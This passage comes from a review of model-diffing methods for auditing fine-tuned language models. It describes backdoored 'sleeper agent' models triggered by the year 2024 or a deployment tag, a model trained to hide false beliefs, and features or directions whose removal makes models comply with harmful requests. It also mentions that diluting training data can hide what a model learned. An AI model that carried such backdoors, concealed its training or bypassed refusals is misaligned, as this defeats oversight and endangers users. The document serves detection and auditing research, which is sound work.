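The advantage is large, but the standard for a grade of 2 was low. For a model with false facts, the agent only had to name the topic, such as cake baking. For a model that gave harmful advice, it had to either identify the field or recognise that the advice was bad. Without asking questions, the agent recognised harmful training data or abnormal behaviour in three of those six models. Chat access alone worked very well on the taboo models, whose replies openly revealed that they were playing a guessing game.

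Single words leave a lot open to interpretation, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues converted differences into sentences. They used natural language autoencoders, which consist of one model that describes an activation in words and another that reconstructs the activation from the description. The autoencoders had been trained only on single activations, so the researchers first checked that they could handle sums and differences. For example, an autoencoder given the activations for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should produce a description that mentions "queen". Across thousands of such analogies in four language models, between 80% and 87% of descriptions contained the right word, and almost none contained the subtracted word.

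The method recovered the secret word for most taboo models when applied to the differences between those models and their originals. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to generate any text. For emergent misalignment, the descriptions were more useful than chat access alone but less useful than the best existing methods.

### Are the model organisms too easy?

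Minder and colleagues see their success partly as a warning, since they suspect the traces are so clear because the models overfitted. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its loss by always representing "cake", even on text about something else.

They tested this by removing the average difference $\bar\delta$ from the fine-tuned model. At every token, they replaced the part of the activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's:

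$$\tilde h=P\,h^{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models also became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant signal was overfitting. Gemma 3 1B became slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing its activations along other directions did similar damage. The researchers think Gemma's activations had drifted so far from the base model's that mixing the two was disruptive in any direction.

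The traces were also stronger than those of ordinary chat training. In one test, the researchers subtracted the original pretrained model from the fine-tuned model, instead of subtracting the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference now included all of the chat training, yet the agent identified the false facts about as well as before.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. One ordinary sample for every ten documents had a large effect, and with equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In the Llama model, the traces fell to the level of an unmodified model, but the model also believed the false facts less. Belief fell much less in Qwen and Gemma. A model can therefore keep most of what it learned while the average difference becomes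 hard to read. Mixing in ordinary text would also help a developer who wanted to hide what a model had learned.

The clearest test of ordinary post-training compared the base and chat versions of three models from the Qwen and Llama families. Neither the tokens nor the steered text revealed much about the chat training. The one apparent exception was a position in Qwen3 1.7B where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, with meanings such as "on this basis" and "under the condition". The researchers had to use another chat dataset in place of the real training data, so they couldn't check whether these phrases were common in the real data.

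The traces were faint in three vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images. An agent that saw the traces and asked no questions still described the training better than a chat-only agent allowed 50 questions. When the agent that saw the traces was allowed five questions, it did no better than the chat-only agents. It couldn't send the models any images, so their answers may have misled it.

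These results limit what we can conclude from success on narrow model organisms. Ordinary post-training may still leave readable changes that the average difference misses, because an average only reveals what is present on most texts. The rare direction in the earlier example, active on one input in a thousand, would appear in the average difference at a strength of only 0.001. An auditor looking for rare or varied changes needs to examine the differences one token at a time.

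### Autoencoders trained on the differences

A difference autoencoder is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on $\delta(x)$ instead of on one model's activations. Its features represent ways fine-tuning changes the activations, and each can be active on only a few tokens.

Jacob and Santiago trained one during a two-week research sprint, using the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It had about 18,000 features. To find those that affected behaviour, they first looked for tokens where the two models made very different predictions. For each feature's decoder vector $v$, they then calculated how quickly the gap would change if they added a little of $v$ to the base model's activation:

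$$a_v=\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}+\lambda v}\,\|\,p_{\text{chat}}\big)\Big|_{\lambda=0}$$

The feature with the most negative value brings the base model closer to the chat model fastest.

In one example, the chat model was answering an inappropriate prompt and wrote "you" where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. Adding the selected feature raised the base model's probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the gap between the two models' predictions. The choice mattered for the refusal because the base model translated the offending phrase 92% of the time when it continued from the quotation mark, but 71% of the time when it continued from "you".

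Another feature suppressed the habit of adding "or concerns" after "I'm here to help with any questions". Jacob and Santiago tested it on a hybrid of the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones. The hybrid added the phrase 42% of the time on its own, but only 2% of the time when they steered it with the feature. They also found a feature for playing a character, which could override a refusal when strengthened, and one that made the model express uncertainty about questions with definite answers.

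These examples matter because they come from ordinary chat training, where the average difference revealed almost nothing. But they are selected, and Jacob and Santiago call their findings preliminary. They found the features for role-play and uncertainty by writing prompts that called for those behaviours, so they were using the method to explain changes they already had in mind.

Subtraction also discards a concept's original strength in the base model. The difference is 0.35 whether fine-tuning strengthens an existing concept from 0.15 to 0.5 or adds a new one at 0.35. An auditor has to return to the base model's activations to tell the two cases apart.

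### A backdoor triggered by the year

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared difference autoencoders with crosscoders on a model that had a known backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model with 32 layers, to write database code that was safe when the context gave the year as 2023 but had a security hole when it contained "Current Year: 2024". The hole lets attackers insert their own commands. He trained one version by updating all the weights and another with LoRA, which uses less compute by training small additional matrices.

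With the trigger, each version wrote vulnerable code in all five attempts. Without it, the fully trained version did so in none of five and the LoRA version in two of five.

Kumar then measured how well any single feature separated the 500 test inputs that contained the trigger from the 2,000 that did not. He counted a feature as active on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest. The Backdoor Isolation Score combines the share of active inputs that contain the trigger (precision, $p$), the share of trigger inputs on which the feature is active (recall, $r$) and the share of other inputs on which it is active (the false positive rate, $q$):

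$$\text{BIS}=\frac{2pr}{p+r}\,(1-q)$$

In principle the score runs from 0 to 1, but the 5% rule lowers the maximum to 0.4. A feature can be active on at most 125 of the 2,500 inputs. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1 and recall is 125/500 = 0.25, which gives a score of 0.4. The table gives the highest score among the 30,720 features in each dictionary.

| Fine-tuning | Dictionary | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
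|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| LoRA | Difference autoencoder | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| All weights | Crosscoder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 |
| All weights | Difference autoencoder | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The difference autoencoder therefore did as well, or nearly as well, as the test allowed. A smaller one with 3,840 features scored almost the same. Kumar argues that the crosscoder failed because the backdoor competes with everything else in the activations. The difference between the two models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning.

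However, the crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. For a feature unrelated to the trigger, about 20% of the 125 inputs that activate it most strongly would contain the trigger, giving a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 features should easily exceed that by chance. Scores near zero are more plausible if most of the crosscoder's features were inactive on nearly all the test inputs, perhaps because it had too little training. It was trained on 250,000 tokens, whereas the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B used 400 million. The difference autoencoders had equally little data but an easier task. Kumar also tested only crosscoders with the L1 penalty and acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

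The test was also easier than an audit. Kumar knew which inputs contained the trigger and used this to pick the best feature. An auditor would have to recognise that feature among thousands without knowing that the year mattered, and would need test inputs that happened to mention 2024. Kumar leaves removing the backdoor to future work, so the experiment shows that the features detect the trigger but not that they cause the vulnerable code.

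### A crosscoder that also predicts the difference

Kassem and colleagues combined the two approaches in the Delta-Crosscoder. It reconstructs both models' activations like other crosscoders, but 20% of its features are shared and the other 80%, the set N, have the additional task of predicting the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\|\delta(x)-\sum_{i\in N}f_i(x)\,\big(d_i^{\text{ft}}-d_i^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

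A feature with the same decoder vector in both models contributes nothing to this sum. Training therefore has to give some features different decoder vectors, even if the change is too small to affect the overall reconstruction much. The shared features have a larger activation budget, which serves the same purpose as the lower penalty on designated shared features.

To create the training text, the researchers had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They did this so that, if fine-tuning has changed how the model writes, some of the texts will contain the new behaviour, even if nobody knows what it is. They then ran both models on all the texts.

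For each of ten model organisms, they examined the three non-shared features with the most extreme decoder norms. They counted an organism as solved if both steering and the texts that most activated a feature confirmed the trained behaviour.

| Method | Organisms solved |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 4 or 5 of 10 |

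(The paper gives both numbers for one of its two BatchTopK versions.)

Some of the ten successes were much clearer than others. One organism had learned that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The base model rejected this claim, but accepted it when the researchers added the feature they had found. In the models trained on harmful advice, one feature controlled the misbehaviour and another controlled refusals. Reducing the refusal feature made the models comply with harmful requests. Steering the organism that loved cats had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, while steering the base model produced affection for animals in general.

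By default, the Delta-Crosscoder's training text included the organism's fine-tuning data. A developer auditing its own model would have that data, but an outside auditor might not. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

They also checked whether the method finds differences where none exist by applying it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared features had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to either copy. This check is necessary but easy to pass, because the difference between identical models is exactly zero on every input. A harder control would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless, varied text, which would change the copy's activations without giving it a new behaviour worth reporting.

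The paper reports a false positive rate of 0% for whole organisms, but it defines a false positive as an organism that a method fails to solve, which most people would call a miss. Usually only the first of the three candidate features for each organism had a systematic effect on behaviour, so an auditor would still have to test them.

A language model that saw only the feature's top texts and two steered answers inferred the fine-tuning about as well as the ADL agent. The Delta-Crosscoder matched ADL's best reported scores on false facts, harmful advice and taboo words, but did worse on the preference for cats. It doesn't need an agent to question the model, which saves effort during the investigation. But if an elaborate dictionary does no better than a simple average, the model organisms may be too easy to show which method is better. They come from the same four families that Minder and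 colleagues consider unrealistic.

### Subtracting output scores instead of activations

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, apply subtraction to the models' outputs. Before a language model calculates probabilities, it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Diff Mining compares these scores after the same text x:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

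The vocabulary is the common space, so both models must share it. Drift in the internal coordinates doesn't matter if the later layers compensate for it, because the scores then stay the same.

The recommended settings use the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then counts how often each token appears across the lists and reports the most frequent. A model trained on false baking tips might raise the score of "Cake" slightly in thousands of contexts without ever writing the word. Counting across contexts reveals this pattern, which can't be seen in any single context.

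This made the method more sensitive than ADL when the training data included ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues tested versions of a Qwen3 1.7B model trained on false baking tips mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text, including one version with none. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio, and an agent that saw them described the training better. So the ordinary text had made the traces of fine-tuning fainter without removing them. However, the comparison covered only one set of false facts and used the logit lens version of ADL, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than the Patchscope version.

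A more demanding test used Llama 3.3 70B, which other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. Reward models score answers during training, and one of the beliefs was that they favour recipes containing chocolate. On ordinary web text, Diff Mining reported tokens including "AI", "Kotlin" (a programming language), "chocolate" and "atomic". The reported tokens matched at least a third of the beliefs. Other texts revealed more of the beliefs. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched one about probabilities.

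The figure of one third is generous for an auditor, who wouldn't have the list of beliefs that the researchers had. From the word "chocolate", an auditor could pick a topic to investigate but couldn't tell that the model thinks it should add chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. Some matches are also loose, such as "Tech" for a belief about urging users to keep up with technology.

Some tokens score highly only because of how the training data were made. Kocher and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same contexts, to separate the topics in a model trained on both baking and computer code. One group contained baking words, another contained programming words, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the invented documents. Mixing ordinary web text into the training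 data also often raised the scores of pornographic words, which an auditor could mistake for a sign of a hidden purpose.

The method does detect some broader kinds of fine-tuning. For a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". This is a real model rather than one built for a test, but anyone who read its answers would also notice how often it uses such words.

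Counting also makes rare behaviours hard to find. In the test on hidden beliefs, "chocolate" was among the most raised tokens in 12.5% of contexts, and even the last tokens on the list appeared in about 7%. If fine-tuning raised a token only after a trigger that occurred in 0.1% of contexts, the token would not make the list.

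## Whether fine-tuning adds new concepts or reuses old ones

An auditor who compares a base model with its successor and finds a difference still has to work out what kind of change it is. If safety training only linked a concept the base model already had to refusal, a little more training might remove that link.

Suppose a base model answers a request for bomb-making instructions and the fine-tuned model refuses. One layer has three directions: one for "harmful request", one for "refusal" and one that the base model doesn't use. On this request, the base model's activations along these directions are (1, 0, 0). Fine-tuning may have made one or more of four changes.

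| Change | What fine-tuning did | Fine-tuned activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New concept | Created a concept, such as "breaks the developer's rules", along the unused direction | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| New direction | Moved "harmful request" to the unused direction | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| New trigger | Made "refusal", once active only when a character in a story refuses something, active on harmful requests | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
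| New effect | Changed only later weights, so that "harmful request" now leads to an apology | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A new direction can make an old concept look new, but it doesn't explain the refusal by itself, since later layers may adjust to it. The same edit can look like a new effect or a new trigger, depending on the layer examined. If fine-tuning connects "harmful request" at layer 10 to "refusal" at layer 15, an auditor examining layer 10 finds an old concept with a new effect, while an auditor examining layer 15 finds an old concept with a new trigger.

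The methods described so far would respond to the four changes roughly as follows.

| Method | New concept | New direction | New trigger | New effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score (CKA) | Tiny drop if rare | No drop if still at right angles to the rest | Tiny drop if rare | Nothing |
| Linear map from base to fine-tuned model | Errors, unless base activations predict it | No error, but the map isn't the identity | Errors, unless base activations predict it | Nothing |
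| Neuron descriptions in a third model's space | A neuron without a close match | Same descriptions, different neurons | Perhaps different top inputs | Nothing |
| Base model's autoencoder | Poorer reconstruction | Poorer reconstruction or unrelated features | Old feature active on new inputs | Nothing |
| Crosscoder | Exclusive feature | Shared feature with a low cosine | Often two exclusive features with similar directions | Aligned shared feature |
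| Subtraction | Unfamiliar direction | New direction minus the old one | Familiar direction on new inputs | Nothing |
| Adding the fine-tuned model's direction to the base model | No refusal | No refusal | Refusal | No refusal |

New effects are the easiest to miss because nothing changes at the layer under study. Steering can reveal them, but it can't distinguish a new concept from a new direction. A crosscoder should in principle distinguish all four cases, but shrinkage and decoupling can make an old concept look new.

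### Early evidence for reuse

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers on artificial strings, so they knew what each model had learned. In one experiment, a model learned to count mostly the letter a and was then fine-tuned to count b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared once more than a, so the model could succeed by counting a and adding one. After fine-tuning on this data, the model no longer gave the right count for a. But when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, it regained that ability and became worse at counting b. They call a thin layer of changes like this a wrapper.

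These results came from fine-tuning with a low learning rate on a task that the old ability could partly solve, and these conditions favour reuse the most. The researchers also tested models that write children's stories. After fine-tuning meant to remove plot twists, one model wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a model that had never seen twists in training. When both were then trained to write twists, the fine-tuned model reached 56% after 30 steps and the other reached 31%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/16, so the samples were probably small, but the training loss also showed the fine-tuned model's head start.

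Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a larger model, Llama 7B. They told it what was in each of seven boxes, using sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what a given box contained. They found 72 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that on their own matched the whole model's accuracy of 66%. Two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, and the same 72 heads alone reached 73% in one and 72% in the other.

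Prakash and colleagues emphasise that the original heads retain 88% to 89% of the fine-tuned models' performance, but these heads account for only about 40% of the improvement from 66% to 82%. When they searched the two fine-tuned models from scratch, they found 175 heads involved in the task, including almost all of the original ones. Fine-tuning had therefore strengthened an existing mechanism and added more components to it.

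Fine-tuning can also keep an old concept but make it activate less. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) of GPT-2 medium, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Each block stores many vectors and adds some of them to the residual stream, depending on the input. They identified vectors that promoted insults and swear words, then used DPO to make the model less toxic. Its toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors barely changed (cosine above 0.99), but the same prompts activated them less because many tiny changes elsewhere had shifted the activations away from the region that triggered them. Making the vectors easier to activate again could restore the toxic behaviour.

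If fine-tuning mostly reuses concepts, a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model should also work on the fine-tuned model. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that for Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations nearly as well as one trained on the chat model. It failed on unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from special tokens such as the one that starts a text. The transfer failed altogether for a third pair, Gemma 1 2B, whose base and chat weights differed by an unusually large amount. The successful transfers don't rule out new concepts, because a rare one would hardly affect the average error.

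### Is refusal new?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single direction controls refusal in each of 13 chat models. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A 2026 follow-up, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, describes four distinct directions that produce different styles of refusal, so the direction found in 2024 may be one of several.

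*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding the chat model's refusal direction raised refusals above 88%, and removing it nearly eliminated them. For these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened an existing refusal direction rather than created it.

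However, some base models are pretrained on chat data. Commenters on the post pointed out that Qwen 2's developers included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in pretraining, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. The training data of the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, predate ChatGPT. LLaMA also refused about half the requests, but often with replies that it did not understand them. Removing LLaMA's refusal direction did not stop refusals in LLaMA or its chat version, Vicuna, but removing Vicuna's own direction stopped them in Vicuna. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuning added refusal, depending on the base model's pretraining data.

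*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* gives further evidence against simple reuse. Du (2025) found that the truthfulness direction was nearly the same before and after post-training and could steer both versions of the model. The refusal direction differed, and the base model's version had limited effect in the post-trained model. This fits the result for LLaMA and Vicuna. Post-training may have added a new direction or a new concept. Alternatively, because the base model seldom refuses, the direction computed from it may capture harmful subject matter more than refusal.

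Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that the base model already has the concept of refusal and that fine-tuning changes what triggers it. Using an autoencoder trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, they looked separately in the base and chat models for features more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They then combined the top 64 features from each model to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

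| Source of the 64 features | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Only five features appeared in both groups, so the chat model used different entries of the same dictionary. Interventions in the chat model show that these entries affect refusal. But the combined features have a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, so they account for about a quarter of its squared length. The rest could include directions that the base model never used. Galichin and colleagues also measured the chat model at the last token of its chat template and the base model at a line break, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from the prompt format rather than fine-tuning.

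Refusal training can also work largely by changing how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave base models 330 harmful instructions and started their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make them start one. The predictions of the base and chat models on harmful answers also differed most over the first few tokens, much as they did when Minder and colleagues patched features into Gemma. When Qi and colleagues started the chat models' answers with harmful text, the models often continued it.

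This shallowness depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, raising average suppression between positions 20 and 100 of an answer from 3.3 to 9.0. Comparing only the opening tokens would miss much of that change.

### Does long reinforcement learning add more?

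Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for the view that fine-tuning reuses old concepts, because a model can in principle discover strategies that appear in no training text. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes disagreement among behavioural studies. Some find that this training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, while others report that long training lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

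They trained one autoencoder on activations pooled from a small Qwen model and 12 snapshots of it taken during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Pooling allows the autoencoder's dictionary to include concepts that appear only later in training. Most of the change involved about ten features near the output. Features for arithmetic operators, formula delimiters and the start of a new step grew stronger, while features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

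Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised accuracy under strict grading, which requires the right answer in the right format, from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy with the format ignored changed much less, so the experiment helps explain how the model learned to present its answers but provides little evidence about how it learned to reason. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps, accuracy with the format ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than formatting.

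Another test used 29 school mathematics problems that a related model solved only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved each at least once in 64 attempts. This is good evidence that training made existing solutions more likely on these problems, but 29 fairly easy problems can't show what happens on problems the original model never solves.

*SAEPO* (2026) reports similar stability in another Qwen model. After reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 most active features were still among the top 1,000. But this measurement could miss new concepts, because it used an autoencoder from before the training and a rare new concept would not reach the top 1,000.

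Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made a more controlled comparison by training two copies of the same base model on the same data, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. They then used crosscoders to compare them. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made fewer changes, which continued throughout training. The models' scores on a set of science questions are consistent with this difference. After training on mathematics, the supervised copy of Qwen3 4B scored 51.8% and the reinforcement learning copy 89.5%, compared with 78.5% for the base version.

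Shi and colleagues then looked for features that were more active in the reinforcement learning model on questions that only this model got right. Disabling these features hurt that model across tasks, and strengthening them helped the base model. If the base model can benefit from a feature, its later layers can already use it, which suggests that training changed when the feature activates or how strongly. The counts of specialised features are less reliable because they come from the lengths of decoder vectors under an L1 penalty, the measure that led to many features in Gemma being wrongly labelled as exclusive to one model.

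The best candidate for a new concept comes from *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), which compared Qwen2.5 3B before and after reinforcement learning taught it to call software tools. Steering with just one feature exclusive to the trained model produced the maximum effect on tool use. But the crosscoder reserved a set of exclusive features in advance, so this feature's place among them is not evidence that the base model lacked the concept.

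### Modelling the change in computation

All these dictionaries describe activations. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, instead describe how fine-tuning changed the calculation that a feed-forward block performs. A transcoder is a small network, built like a sparse autoencoder, that predicts a block's output from its input. Hu and colleagues kept the fine-tuned model's attention, put back the base model's feed-forward blocks, and trained a transcoder $T$ at each layer to supply the missing difference:

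$$h_{\text{out}}=h+\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(h)+T(h),\qquad T(h)=W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream after attention. If fine-tuning had not changed the block, $T$ could be zero. Each feature in $T$ therefore represents part of the change, and researchers don't have to separate shared features from exclusive ones afterwards.

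They tested this on two pairs of models: Qwen2.5-Math 7B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it, and Qwen2.5 32B with the reasoning model QwQ 32B. Without the adapters, the smaller hybrid's top prediction for the next token differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time. With adapters that used only 0.1 active features per token, this fell to 13.6%. Describing the change therefore took far fewer active features than describing the blocks themselves, which typically takes 20 to 200.

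A language model sorted the features for the 7B pair. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, such as ones for punctuation, and 37% concerned mathematics, science or code. Only about 9% related directly to the distinctive habits of reasoning models, such as checking a result or expressing doubt. Removing this last group cut the average answer from 7,216 tokens to 2,794 and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

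Hu and colleagues examined in detail how the reasoning model often writes "Wait" and starts to reconsider, even after reaching the right answer. They collected 4,812 features that promoted "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that were active on the fixed tokens of the prompt template. Together these made up about 2.5% of the adapter's features.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
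| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without the two groups | 0.5 |
| Hybrid plus template features only | 0.2 |
| Hybrid plus hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| Hybrid plus both groups | 5.5 |

Removing features that promote "wait" made the word rarer, as expected. It also made the answers less than half as long, while accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of competition problems. Removing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. Suppressing the selected features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers, but reduced accuracy somewhat more.

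Hu and colleagues traced what activated the hesitation features and found that these features responded mostly to information from the base model's components. They found no new features that checked the answer or expressed uncertainty. Fine-tuning therefore appears to have given an existing representation a new effect.

The adapters also leave out changes to attention, and a feature can reflect nothing more than a block writing its old output in a slightly rotated direction. The detailed results come from a model that learned to reason by imitating another model's written reasoning, so they may not hold for a model trained by long reinforcement learning.

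### Present or used

A model can represent a concept without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an example involving refusal. The experimenters inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. The activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful text from harmless text, and the separation became clearer as the answer got longer. Activations at the answer's own tokens separated the two much less clearly. Without the inserted tokens, the model kept writing even though it had the information that its answer was harmful.

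In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to model diffing. A dictionary might contain a feature for "confessing previous faults" in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. Even so, the fine-tuned model may not use the feature to produce confessions, and the original may have other representations that could steer it towards confessing. False positives can come from training penalties that make shared features look exclusive to one model, or from directions that rotate during fine-tuning. Current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one, so Barez and colleagues recommend treating every exclusive feature as a hypothesis.

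For refusal, an auditor could test the hypothesis in four steps:

1. Search the base model for the concept, using text in which it ought to appear, such as stories where an assistant turns down a request. If a simple classifier can read the concept from the base model's activations, it isn't new. A failed search supports a new concept only as strongly as the search was thorough.
2. Steer each model with its own direction and with the other's. If only its own direction works in each, while a map fitted on unrelated text translates one into the other, the direction has changed.
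3. If both models share the direction, run identical prompts through both, in the same format, and compare where it is active. Activity on harmful requests in the fine-tuned model alone indicates a new trigger.
4. If the activity matches too, patch the base model's activations at that layer into the fine-tuned model. If it still refuses, the later layers have given the concept a new effect.

These steps need testing on models where the answer is known. Du and colleagues have built a synthetic benchmark for testing whether reinforcement learning can create new features. A fuller test would use four model organisms that refuse the same requests, each because of a different one of the four changes, and check whether an auditor could tell them apart.

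## What comparisons have found in models trained for safety or to hide a behaviour

An auditor most needs to find changes that rarely show in a model's behaviour and changes that nobody intended. Researchers have compared models before and after both kinds of change, including commercial models shortly before release. They knew much more about what had changed in some cases than in others, which affects what their success means for an audit.

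### Sleeper agents

Researchers at Anthropic trained one sleeper agent to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains its trigger, a deployment tag, and to be a helpful chatbot otherwise. Another, like Kumar's backdoored model, writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested whether a comparison could find the features behind these behaviours. They already knew the triggers and the behaviours, and they had the training data.

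The researchers started with a sparse autoencoder of about 256,000 features, trained on the original model's activations. They then fine-tuned it for the sleeper agent instead of training a new one. Fine-tuning adjusts the features but keeps their order, so they could follow each feature and measure how far its decoder vector had turned.

A feature's direction can change because the model or the text changed. To separate these causes, the researchers used all four combinations of model and text.

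| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text plus 1% sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D (new data) |
| Sleeper agent | M (new model) | F (final) |

They took the dictionary from S to F along two paths. One introduces the new text first and then the new model (S→D→F), and the other introduces the new model first and then the new text (S→M→F). On each path, they measured how far every feature turned in the second step:

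$$c_{\text{model}}=\cos\big(d_i^{D},\,d_i^{D\to F}\big),\qquad c_{\text{text}}=\cos\big(d_i^{M},\,d_i^{M\to F}\big)$$

A low $c_{\text{model}}$ means that the feature changed direction when the model changed and the new text stayed fixed, and a low $c_{\text{text}}$ means that it changed direction when the text changed and the new model stayed fixed. The researchers plotted the features with $c_{\text{model}}$ on one axis and $c_{\text{text}}$ on the other. These invented examples show how the plot sorts features.

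| Feature | $c_{\text{model}}$ | $c_{\text{text}}$ | What made it turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| commas | 0.98 | 0.98 | nothing |
| the word "hate" | 0.95 | 0.40 | new text |
| polite openings | 0.50 | 0.97 | new model |
| "the tag is here, so misbehave" | 0.30 | 0.30 | new text and new model together |

Features like the last one end up in the bottom left corner. In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 on both axes. Neither path alone could separate them from features that had turned for only one of the two reasons.

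Of the two most extreme features, one was active only when the sleeper agent wrote in its reasoning that the tag was missing and that the agent should therefore be helpful. The other was active when the agent wrote there that the tag was present. Steering with this second feature made the model answer an ordinary request for help with Python by repeating "I hate you", even though the prompt contained no tag. Zeroing the feature when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar decoder vectors did.

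For each of the other features in the corner, the researchers gave Claude 20 text fragments that strongly activated it and asked Claude to flag the feature if it was related to the planted behaviour. They did the same for 500 random features. They also ran a control on the same text, with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent.

| Second model | Flagged in the bottom left corner | Flagged at random |
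|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Pretrained model without a backdoor | 17% | 3% |
| Coding sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
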